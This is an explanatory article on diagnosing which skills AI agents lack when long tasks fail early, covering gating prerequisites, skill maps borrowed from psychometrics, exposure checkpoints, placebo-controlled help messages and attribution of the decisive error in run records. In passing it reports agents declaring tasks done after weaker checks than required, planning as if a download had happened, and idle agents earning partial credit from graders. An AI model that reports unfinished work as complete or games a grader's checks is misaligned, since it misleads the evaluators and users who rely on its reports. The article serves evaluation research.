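# Diagnosing which skills an AI agent lacks when a long task fails early

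## Why a failed task does not show which skill was missing

Skill diagnosis is the attempt to work out from a test-taker's successes and failures which abilities it has and which it lacks. Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of mental ability, have practised it on school pupils for more than forty years, and researchers are now trying it on AI agents. In most written exams, a pupil who cannot do question 1 can still try question 2, but an agent that fails the first stage of a long task never reaches the second. Its failure therefore gives no direct evidence about the skills that the second stage needs.

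### Agents, runs and long tasks

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It starts from an instruction, observes its surroundings (a file system, a web page, a database), chooses and carries out an action, looks at the result and updates its record of what has happened so far. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* and add that an error at any point can carry over into later rounds. To work this way, the model needs a scaffold, the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop itself. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, "an agent" therefore means the scaffold and the model working together. When an agent seems to lack an ability, the cause may be a tool missing from the scaffold.

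A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ because the model's outputs vary.

A long-horizon task is one that takes many actions, with later ones depending on earlier ones. Its length is the smallest number of actions an ideal performer would need, so a simple task is still short even if an agent takes fifty actions on it. Wang and colleagues give the example of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website, which needs eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. From here on, "step" means a stage of a task that an agent can attempt only after the earlier stages have succeeded.

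Evaluators usually score long tasks only by whether the agent completed the whole task. A program can check a finished product easily and in the same way every time, while an agent's report about its own work is weak evidence. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the evaluator needs to check whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also warns against grading agents on a prescribed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, though the same guide recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. But a single pass-or-fail score gives little information about why an agent failed. Most benchmarks for software setup judge the agent by whether the final installation runs. According to *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025), this obscures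 where and why the setup went wrong.

### An agent that fails at installation

Suppose a team wants to test an agent's statistical skill and gives it the code repository of a research project it has never seen. The agent must first get the code running, which means finding library versions that work together, compiling what needs compiling and downloading the data. Then it must choose the right statistical analysis and carry it out. Statistics is the domain skill, the one under test. Installation is a gating prerequisite, or gate, meaning something an agent must do before it gets any chance to use the domain skill. The agent hits a version conflict while installing the libraries, gets no further and scores zero.

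Installation often stops agents. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, all in the same scaffold, on setting up the code behind 51 published research projects on a fresh cloud machine that lacked even a graphics driver. It checked each setup by running a small version of an experiment from the project's paper. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks and the worst, GPT-5.4-Mini, on 7.8%. In *SetupX* (2026), the agent failed on one repository even after several retries because the repository's optional links to two machine-learning libraries, TensorFlow and JAX, needed exact version matches. An installation can also look finished when it doesn't work. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), agents often installed the packages and made the graphics processors visible, but the research code still crashed. Even a minimal run on an ordinary processor worked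 for only 51.7% to 58.6% of the repositories where it applied, depending on the agent.

Many evaluations don't reveal setup failures because, as *EnvAgent* (2026) notes, most coding agents start in an environment that already runs. Newer benchmarks, several of which *HerAgent* (2026) lists, test the setup itself.

At least four explanations fit the zero in the example.

| Explanation | Has the setup skill? | Has the statistical skill? | What stopped the run | Score |
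|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the setup skill is missing | No | Yes | A conflict the agent cannot resolve | 0 |
| Both skills are missing | No | No | A conflict the agent cannot resolve | 0 |
| The agent slipped | Yes | Yes | A mistake it usually avoids | 0 |
| The environment was faulty | Unknown | Unknown | A fault outside the agent's control | 0 |

Slips are common enough to take seriously. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and some of that variation remained even with the model's sampling randomness set to zero. A benchmark average can move that far only if a fair number of tasks flip between pass and fail.

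An agent may fail a task because the task itself is faulty, and faulty tasks are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken, some because hidden tests check for details that the instructions never mention. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a command line. One general cause it gives is drift, in which outside software changes after a benchmark's release and a working task breaks. Scores rose by up to 12 points after the defects were repaired. A later version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has new limits on time, processors and memory, and agents hit fewer timeouts and errors under them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing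 published computational results, and 95% after staff fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. One fault was a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…".

Some of these explanations are easy to rule out. If the same agent completes the installation on other runs, it has the setup skill at least some of the time, and the failure was probably a slip. If it fails all of 100 runs, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the agent. With a reference solution, evaluators can check that the task is solvable. For DeployBench, Wang and colleagues wrote a setup script for every task and confirmed that all 51 scripts passed.

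The agent may lack only the setup skill, or it may lack the statistical skill as well. Repeating the run can't show which, because the agent fails before it reaches the analysis, where it would need the statistical skill. Psychometric models can only guess whether this agent has that skill, based on how other agents behave.

### The step, the error and the missing skill

People discussing a failed run tend to merge three questions: at which step the run stopped, what error stopped it, and which lasting skill the agent lacks. The run's record often shows the step and sometimes the error. The skill is a property of the agent, and a single run is weak evidence of which one is missing.

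In the repository example, the run stopped at installation, on a request for two incompatible library versions. The agent may not understand version constraints, or it may understand them but have lost track of one it read forty actions earlier. Or the scaffold may have cut off the part of the error message that named the conflict. The record would end with the same failed command in all three cases, but the deficits are different, and the third is in the scaffold rather than the model.

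Wang and colleagues, in their study of long tasks, also ask "where" and "why" agents break, but they use "where" to mean the task length at which success collapses and "why" to mean one of seven categories of failure, such as planning errors, false assumptions or forgetting an instruction. One failed run can fall into several categories at once. In one of their examples, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent does not notice and goes on issuing commands that depend on a change that never happened. A label like "failed to detect a change in the environment" describes that run well, but it does not show whether the agent generally cannot read error messages or only missed this one.

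DeployBench illustrates the difference between an error and a missing skill. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided it was done, usually after a weaker check than the task required. One task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. The hidden check runs the project's own training script on 64 examples for three training steps, so an agent that stopped after confirming that the library loads could fail. Wang and colleagues call this a problem of judging completion. That seems to describe the error correctly, but it is less clear that the agents have a lasting deficit. The prompt told every agent to "run a simple test", and some may just have taken that literally.

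### What depends on the answer

To improve the agent, a developer must decide which skill to train. Practice with version conflicts will help an agent that cannot install software, but will do little for one that installs it competently and then stops too early. If the agent also lacks the statistical skill, the developer will find out only after fixing the installation, which slows the diagnosis.

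Which skill matters when choosing between agents depends on who does the rest of the work. A research group whose engineers maintain a working installation needs an agent that is good at statistics, and the agent's ability to resolve library conflicts matters little. End-to-end scores can lead such a group to choose the wrong agent. Even within installation, a total score hides differences. On DeployBench, GPT-5.3-Codex beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 51.0% to 47.1% overall and by 52.0% to 32.0% on machine-learning projects, most of which need a graphics processor, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro led by 63.2% to 52.6% on computer-systems projects. That lead amounts to two of the 19 systems projects, so it is weak evidence, but the machine-learning gap is wider.

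Knowing why an agent failed matters more when the skill is dangerous. OpenAI uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Suppose evaluators test whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, and it fails while installing a tool. The failure is reassuring only if the agent lacks the ability to attack, because otherwise a user could install the tool by hand in an afternoon and let the agent continue. Blocked abilities also appear in benchmark data. When Buchanan and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model with a different scaffold, accuracy fell by as much as 29.9 points, but more time per task closed the gap, so the model had been able to do the work and had run out of time.

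*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that strong performance on separate sub-tasks does not reliably lead to success on the full task. An agent that does the statistics well on a prepared installation may still be unable to finish the whole job unaided.

### Skill maps and skill profiles

A diagnosis usually starts from a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and cells that record success or failure. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that school tests and AI benchmarks both produce this kind of table, with students or models in the rows, and that most cells are empty because nobody takes every test. In both fields, the analyst has to infer ability from the answers because it can't be observed directly.

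To identify missing skills from this table, the analyst also needs a skill map, which psychometricians call a Q-matrix. This is a second table, of ones and zeros, that shows which skills each task requires. The full repository task has a one under setup and a one under statistics. A variant in which the team has already installed the code has a one under statistics only. The diagnosis produces a skill profile, which lists the skills an agent has and those it lacks. An agent that keeps failing the full task but keeps passing the variant probably has the profile "statistics yes, setup no". With results from the full task alone, the map can't show whether a failing agent lacks setup, statistics or both.

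*Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) traces the skill map to Kikumi Tatsuoka's work, published in 1983, on the misconceptions behind students' errors. She faced much the same problem as someone diagnosing a failed run. *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (Tatsuoka, 1987) notes that only the answers are observable, and that they show both how many are right and which ones. Two people with the same total can need quite different help. Teachers College's profile of her, *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, gives the example of two students who both scored 500 on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. One had trouble with grammatically complex texts, and the other with applying general background knowledge.

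Several answers together can identify the rule a student is using when one answer can't. *Psychometric approach to error analysis on response patterns of achievement tests* (Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues, 1980) gives the example of a student who writes that −5 + 6 = +11. The student has evidently ignored the signs and added 5 and 6, but the plus sign in the answer could come from any of three rules: take the sign of the number with the larger absolute value, take the sign of the second number, or always write a plus. The student then writes that +7 + −9 = +16. The first two rules would both have given a minus, because −9 is the second number and has the larger absolute value. Only "always write a plus" fits both answers, and it correctly predicts the student's next answer, −3 + −4 = +7.

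Right answers can also mislead. On the 64-question test in that report, a wrong rule could account for as many as 27 correct answers. Students also switched rules partway through, so *A Probabilistic Model for Diagnosing Misconceptions By The Pattern Classification Approach* (Tatsuoka, 1985) allowed for variable errors instead of assuming that each student always applies the same rule.

Skills taught in school often build on one another, but this assumption needs care when applied to agents. Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000), in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, use a sum of mixed fractions in which adding and multiplying whole numbers are prerequisites for turning a mixed number into an improper fraction. By "prerequisite" they mean that a student who lacks the earlier skills is not expected to have the later one, so failing at whole-number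 addition is evidence that the student can't do the conversion either. In the repository example, the agent must install a library to reach the data, but it doesn't need to know how to install one to know statistics. An analyst who applied the school assumption there would rate the agent poor at statistics only because it could not install a library.

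## Checking whether the agent ever reached the skill being tested

On the repository task, an agent that gets stuck on a version conflict scores zero, and so does one that installs everything but runs the wrong statistical analysis. An evaluator can tell these failures apart by checking whether each run got far enough for the agent to attempt the analysis.

### Crediting a checkpoint

A checkpoint is an observable event that shows a run has made a stated amount of progress. For the repository task, the checkpoints might be that the libraries load together, the data are on disk, a small example runs to the end, and the right analysis has produced a result. The evaluator checks each one separately, so even a failed run leaves a record of which checkpoints the agent reached.

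In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) credit a checkpoint only when the evidence for it appears in the run's record, for example in the output of a command. An agent passes the checkpoint "the data are on disk" when a directory listing shows the files, not when it types the download command, because the download may fail. The evidence must also have been visible to the agent. Evaluators may use their own answer key to check what the agent saw, but they can't credit it with a value it never saw.

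The agent's own claims don't count as evidence. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to judge each item on a task's checklist from displayed tool outputs and file contents alone. If these aren't enough to judge an item, the model abstains, and the item is left out of the score instead of counting as a failure.

Some graders are more lenient. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), a run with a correct final file also gets credit for earlier checkpoints, such as reading the inputs, even if the record lacks the expected evidence. This is sensible for grading, since an agent can hardly produce the right file without reading the inputs, but it biases diagnosis because it fills gaps in the record only for successful runs. Suppose ten runs reach a checkpoint and five of them go on to succeed,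 but the grader misses the evidence of reaching it in one successful run and one failed run. The lenient rule restores only the successful run, so the success rate among runs that reached the checkpoint appears to be 5 of 9 instead of 5 of 10.

### Exposure and the three numbers

Exposure means that the agent has reached the point in a run where it can first use the skill being tested. Shao and colleagues mark this point with a gating checkpoint, which they define as the earliest point at which the agent has the information or state that the skill requires. In the repository example, the agent would reach the checkpoint once it had a working installation with the data loaded.

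The evaluator has to judge where to put the gate. If it is set at "the package manager finished", installations that look complete but crash will count as exposure, and the agent will be blamed for failing at statistics it had no way to run. Setting it at "the agent has chosen a suitable analysis" is too late, because that choice already requires some statistical skill, and runs where the agent lacks it will never be counted.

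With the gate in place, Shao and colleagues report end-to-end success, the share of runs that reach exposure, and the success rate among the runs that reach it. If no run can succeed without passing the gate, end-to-end success is simply the product of the other two. Here are three invented agents with 100 runs each:

| Agent | Reached exposure | Succeeded | End-to-end success | Success after exposure |
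|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 30 | 30% | 91% |
| B | 90 | 30 | 30% | 33% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

Agents A and B have the same end-to-end score but fail at different steps. A rarely gets the code installed, but when it does, it does the statistics well. B installs the code and then gets the statistics wrong. Agent C, from the example, gets stuck on its version conflict every time.

*I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for navigation from one building to another, gives the general arithmetic for multi-stage tasks. If N₀ is the number of runs and Nₖ the number that passed the first k stages, success at stage k is Nₖ / Nₖ₋₁. Multiplying these rates gives the end-to-end rate, whether or not the stages are independent. When no run reaches a stage, the denominator is zero and the rate is undefined. Agent C therefore has no statistics score, rather than a score of zero, and an evaluator would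 have to start it from a working installation to get one. *I2O2I-Nav* also recommends reporting the counts beside the rates, since 91% of 33 runs is better evidence than 91% of 11.

The choice of denominator can change which stage looks hardest. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on configuring the environment in which software will run. The largest group of failures, 110 of 313 (35%), consists of runs in which the agent built the software but never got it to a stable running state. But these are only 12.2% of the runs in which the build succeeded, so most runs that reached this stage passed it. *FeatureArc* (2026), in which coding agents work through a chain of feature requests, uses the same kind of conditional rate and calls it the continuation rate.

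Early stops are still common among the newest agents. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight coding agents, the strongest being GPT-6 Astra, control simulated robots. In 264 tests run under conditions close to those of a real robot, agents failed more often at one stage than at any other. That was the first stage in 65% of these tests. On tasks with at least two stages, the five weaker agents made no progress in 44% to 64% of their failed attempts, and even the three strongest made none in 27% to 36%.

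Runs that stop early still belong in the end-to-end figure. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with a correction mid-task and an ambiguous reply from a tool. Of 360 runs, 329 reached the correction and 310 reached the ambiguous reply. They report those counts separately and keep all the runs in the main comparison, because the runs that reach a given point are a self-selected group.

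### Partial credit measures progress

Many benchmarks turn checkpoints into a single partial-credit score instead. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which sets agents office tasks, uses this formula:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that passes four of five equal checkpoints scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. *HEPTABench* (2026), on high-energy physics, is stricter and gives credit for a stage only if the agent has passed every earlier gate.

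Partial credit is good at detecting changes that a pass-or-fail score misses. Qin and colleagues compared 1,946 pairs of runs, one with a set of written procedures for the agent to follow and one without. The pass-or-fail result stayed the same in 879 pairs, but partial credit rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%.

An average score doesn't show whether the agent ever used the skill being tested. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted checkpoints, the score is the fraction passed, and an agent must pass the sixth to reach the part that tests the skill. One agent stops after the fifth checkpoint in every run. Another completes half of its runs and passes no checkpoints in the rest. Both average 0.5, but the first agent never had a chance to use the skill, while the second succeeded every time it had one.

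An agent can earn credit for doing nothing. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with a scaffold whose tool-calling format the models could not produce. Both completed 0% of the tasks but scored 4.9 out of 100, because some checkpoints only verify that the agent has not damaged existing files. Zhu and colleagues found an agent that had a perfect score on process rules but reached none of its 24 goals. The rules forbid certain actions, so an idle agent breaks none of them. Qin and colleagues also describe a failed run that scored 0.900. Its record supported all nine items on the checklist, but the benchmark's own test rejected the saved file.

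### Finding a value early and using it later

The main experiment by Shao and colleagues shows how much exposure can change a diagnosis. The agent must find a value early on, carry out a series of intermediate actions, and then use the value to get the final result. They wanted to test whether agents can retain the value and use it later, so the gate is the moment when the exact value appears in the run's record. The task comes in three lengths, designed to differ only in the number of required actions between finding the value and using it (2, 8 or 20).

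They first ran two models 15 times each, five times per length. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5. Flash saw the value in only 6 runs, and it succeeded in 5 of those. In nine of its ten failures it never saw the value, so its low end-to-end success rate alone isn't good evidence of a poor memory.

The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for a result of 5 out of 6 extends from about 36% to over 99%. Flash found the value in 4 of 5 runs of the longest version and 1 of 5 runs of each shorter one. This difference is probably chance, because the extra actions come after the value and can't have made it easier to find. The safe conclusion from the 15 runs is that most failures happened before Flash reached the skill being tested.

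In their first attempt to test the cause by intervening, Shao and colleagues reminded the agent of the value when it was time to use it. If memory was the problem, the reminder should have helped. Both runs reached the point of the reminder in only two of five matched pairs, and in those two pairs the agent succeeded with or without it. The experiment therefore provided almost no information about memory, although it confirmed that many runs ended before a reminder could help.

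So Shao and colleagues moved the intervention earlier. In the record of a run that never found the value, they saw the agent repeatedly trying one kind of connection when it needed to explore the environment through another. Other blocked runs looked similar. This suggested a cause, but they treated it as a hypothesis to test, because anyone who reads enough failed runs will find a plausible pattern in them.

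### Targeted help against a placebo

The agent ran three times for each seed, a number that fixes the random details of the task. In the baseline run it got no extra message. In the "rescue" run it got a message explaining which kind of connection each service accepted. In the placebo run it got a useless message with the same number of bytes and lines. Both messages arrived after the agent's second completed command. The rescue message did not reveal the value, where to find it or where to use it, so the agent still had to do the rest of the task.

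The placebo is necessary because any extra message may change how an agent behaves. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) reports that inserting a standard disclaimer, which contained no instructions, at every step slightly changed how closely simulated financial agents kept to their brief (p = 0.041). In the main study by Shao and colleagues, Flash found the value in 64.7% of placebo runs and 72.9% of baseline runs, on the 85 seeds where both were valid. In their five-seed pilot, it did better with the placebo, succeeding in 4 of 5 runs compared with 2 of 5 for the baseline. It is therefore hard to say whether an empty message helps or hurts, but comparing help with the placebo instead of the baseline makes it unnecessary to know.

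The main study used 92 new seeds and the version with 8 intermediate actions, which makes 276 runs. Shao and colleagues fixed the outcome measure and the statistical test in advance. Seven runs crashed because of a fault in the experimental software. Five of these were placebo runs, which left 87 complete pairs of help and placebo. They later repeated the study on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 91 complete pairs. The results for both models were:

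| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where both runs saw the value | 54 | 71 |
| Pairs where only the run with help saw it | 29 | 1 |
| Pairs where only the placebo run saw it | 3 | 19 |
| Pairs where neither run saw it | 1 | 0 |
| Exposure with help | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Exposure with placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Success after exposure, all three conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

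For Gemini 2.5 Flash, help raised exposure by 29.9 percentage points. To check that this was not luck, Shao and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which is designed for matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes. It ignores the 55 pairs in which both runs ended the same way, because they don't favour either message. That leaves 32 pairs. If the help made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour help or placebo, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 29 to 3:

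p = 2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) / 2³² ≈ 0.0000026

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 pairs out of 32, and the 2 in front allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. If anything, this test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that when its nominal false-alarm rate is 5%, the actual rate is barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The crashed runs don't weaken the result either, because Shao and colleagues recalculated it assuming first that all five missing placebo runs had found the value, then that none had, and the evidence that the help worked stayed at least as strong.

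Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 205 of the 210 runs in which it saw the value, and the rate was about the same with help, with the placebo and with no message. Final success therefore rose from 64.4% with the placebo to 94.3% with help, almost exactly as much as exposure did. On this task the model's memory was fine, and its trouble with connections was a real cause of its failures.

### The same help on a newer model

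Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same seeds, messages, message timing and scaffold, and the effect reversed. The newer model found the value in 98.9% of placebo runs but only 79.1% of runs with help. In 19 of the 20 pairs that differed, only the placebo run found the value (p = 0.00004). Finding the value also no longer led to success, since the model failed in 159 of the 249 runs in which it saw the value.

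Final success was also lower with help (30.8% against 44.0%), but the evidence for this is weaker. The pairs split 26 to 14 in favour of the placebo, which gives p = 0.081 on the exact test. The less cautious "mid-p" version that Fagerland and colleagues recommend gives about 0.060, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

With a placebo message, the older model completed 64.4% of the tasks and the newer one 44.0%. These scores alone don't show that the newer model was much better at finding the value and much worse at what came afterwards. Shao and colleagues did not establish why. The later steps include learning where to use the value, taking the eight intermediate actions, using the value and fetching the final result, so 36.1% does not measure memory alone. The scaffold may also have contributed. It capped each reply at 1,024 tokens and ended a run after 12 consecutive formatting errors,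 and these limits may have suited the older model better than the newer one.

The help stopped helping because a model that finds the value 98.9% of the time has almost no room to improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scaffolding, which helps most where a model still makes many correctable errors and can make a strong model perform worse. But nobody seems to know why a true and relevant message made the newer model miss the value in a fifth of its runs.

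Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't find the value, but a later model in the same product line could find it on the same task. Building the help permanently into the scaffold would have made the newer model worse. Results also depend on the scaffold. In the robot tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Evaluators therefore need to repeat a diagnosis whenever the model, scaffold or task changes.

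An old diagnosis can still suggest where to look. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of failed attempts at the same robot test by different agents, using only the three strongest agents. On average, 56% of the pairs failed at the same stage, against 31% expected by chance. Some stages are evidently hard for many agents, though the agents may fail there for different reasons.

### Three designs that proved uninformative

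Shao and colleagues built three other tasks, and in each of them the checkpoints revealed a problem with the design.

One case was an earlier version of the task in which the agent finds a value and uses it later. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 4 of 5 short runs and 2 of 5 long ones, but the long version also required it to discover an additional route. It found the value in all five long runs but found the route in only two, and in both of those it used the value correctly. The lower score came from the added stage, so it is not evidence of worse memory.

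Another task tested whether an agent switches to a fallback when its preferred method stops working. Both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, so there were no failures or differences to explain.

The remaining task tested how an agent reacts to an ambiguous result. Its versions differed in what would happen if the agent tried the same method again. The agents generally switched to another method after the first ambiguous result, and none of the 20 runs reached a second, so the comparison the task was built for never took place. This would have been easy to miss without checkpoints, because the scores of 8 of 10 for Flash and 10 of 10 for Pro looked reasonable. Flash's two failures happened before it had seen any ambiguous result.

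### From an obstacle to a lasting skill

Most of these findings rest on 10 or 15 runs per model. The large samples all come from one task at one length, with one help message and two models from the same company. There is strong evidence that trouble with connections held Gemini 2.5 Flash back in that setting, but this may not hold in others.

The experiment also doesn't show which skill was missing, because the same message would help both a model that didn't know how such services work and one that knew but didn't think to check.

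One way to check whether an error reflects a lasting weakness is to see if it recurs in other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. It proposes an explanation for a failure, then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or output format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer. Given at least three siblings, the system attributes the error to the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, and to the particular task if it never recurs. Anything in between counts as weak evidence. A language model judges whether the error has recurred, so the results depend on how accurately it reads the runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, useful siblings would be tasks with a similar choice of connections but a completely different goal.

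## Finding the decisive error in a record of the run

A failed run leaves a record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Failure attribution means finding the earliest step in that record whose error caused the failure. In the repository example, the run may end at the fortieth command, when the installer rejects two incompatible library versions, but the agent caused the conflict at the sixth, when it pinned one of those versions. A developer who reads only the last error message will try to fix the wrong step.

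Researchers in this area call each entry in the record a "step". From here on, "action" means one such entry, to avoid confusion with the stages of a task.

Attribution can't reveal anything about skills that the run never reached, but it may explain why the agent failed at the gate.

### Which error counts

The field starts from a counterfactual definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistaken action in a failed run qualifies as decisive if replacing it with a correct one, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would make the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. The definition is vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which, read literally, would make almost any early mistake decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure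 Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected action, so the agent may go wrong again.

Other researchers have dropped or changed the requirement that the correction must rescue the run:

- Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers.
- Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, accept every error that the agent left uncorrected and that contributed to the failure. They argue that several errors often combine, and that annotators reading a record can't rerun it to check whether a fix would have worked.
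- Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, mark the first mistake, whether or not the agent recovers. It must be a decision that changes something, be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and take the run off any path to a solution.

Suppose an agent picks the wrong Python version at action 5 and fixes it at action 9. At action 14 it installs an incompatible library, and at action 20 it downloads the wrong dataset. It corrects neither of these later errors, and either one would make the run fail.

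| What the annotator looks for | Answer |
|---|---|
| First mistake | Action 5 |
| First failure without recovery | Action 14 |
| All uncorrected errors that contributed | Actions 14 and 20 |
| A single correction that rescues the run, if the agent otherwise behaves as before | None |

This also happens with real labels. In one run from Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the coordinating agent recovered from the marked error by handing the work to a different agent. Barke and colleagues judged that the run became unrecoverable only later, after an invented file path. A developer who wants one thing to fix may prefer the rescue definition. The mistake at action 5 and its repair are both useful for diagnosing skills, but only the first-mistake definition records the mistake.

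### Asking a language model to read the record

Who&When contains 184 annotated failures by teams of cooperating agents. The short runs have at most 10 actions and the long ones up to 130. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways. It read the whole record at once, or it read one action at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or it decided which half of the record contained the error, then which half of that half, until one action remained. These are the accuracies when GPT-4o did not know the correct answer to the task:

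| Method | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right action | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole record at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One action at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On short runs, all three methods identified the action containing the decisive error less accurately than guessing would. Reading everything at once helped to identify the responsible agent, probably because that judgement depends on the whole conversation. On the longest runs, of 93 actions or more, accuracy in identifying the action fell to nearly zero. But across all the long runs, each method correctly picked out the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, so a count over many runs may be usable even when the individual diagnoses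 are poor.

Newer models are much better at finding the decisive error, though still unreliable. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent commercial models to name the action that caused the failure. The models were right in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. The researchers also trained simple classifiers (linear probes) on the internal activations of small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B named the right action in at most 14.3% of short runs, however it was prompted, while a probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. They conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from what the probes learned about this dataset, since they were trained on labelled examples and the prompted models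 were given none.

### Checking each action against generated rules

AgentRx gives the judging model more evidence. A language model first writes rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools and from any policy the agent must follow. It then adds rules specific to the run, based on what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the action must pass. For example, if an agent working as a shop assistant looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirts, the test can recount the shirts in the tool's output. The system logs every violation with its evidence, and the judging model uses the log to choose the critical action and its category.

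Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs with GPT-5 as the judge. The figures are for naming the exact action:

| Runs | Median length | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed runs from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Flash (cloud-service incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |

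The violations helped most on τ-bench, the only one of the first three sources studied that came with a written policy. They can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent mistakenly planned as if it had downloaded a PDF. The system attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at action 51, but that block was a consequence of the earlier error.

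### Searching a long record

Records of current agents can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and a judge tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore let the judge open files as it needs them. After its first answer, they prompt it three more times to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. As a control, they only ask another copy of the judge to reconsider its answer.

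Their own test set has 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 started with an F1 score of 0.471. (F1 combines the share of reported causes that are right with the share of true causes that the judge reports, and 1 is perfect.) Its score rose to 0.608 when it was told to search further and to 0.479 when it was only told to reconsider. GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 with either instruction, so the instruction to search doesn't always matter. On TELBench, a set of 33 research runs, Opus 4.8 went from 0.091 to 0.152, or from three correct answers to five. On short records, extra turns often led the judge to replace a right answer with a wrong one, since it had little left to read.

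*DeFA* (2026) narrows the search with a graph of how errors feed into one another. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at action 12, a second agent compares the rankings wrongly at action 16, and action 19 reports the resulting count. A language model then judges, for each candidate, whether a correct alternative was feasible and would have made the run succeed. It picks action 16, as the human annotators did. This uses the counterfactual definition, but the model only reasons about the alternative and does not rerun the task with it.

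### Learning from runs without labelled errors

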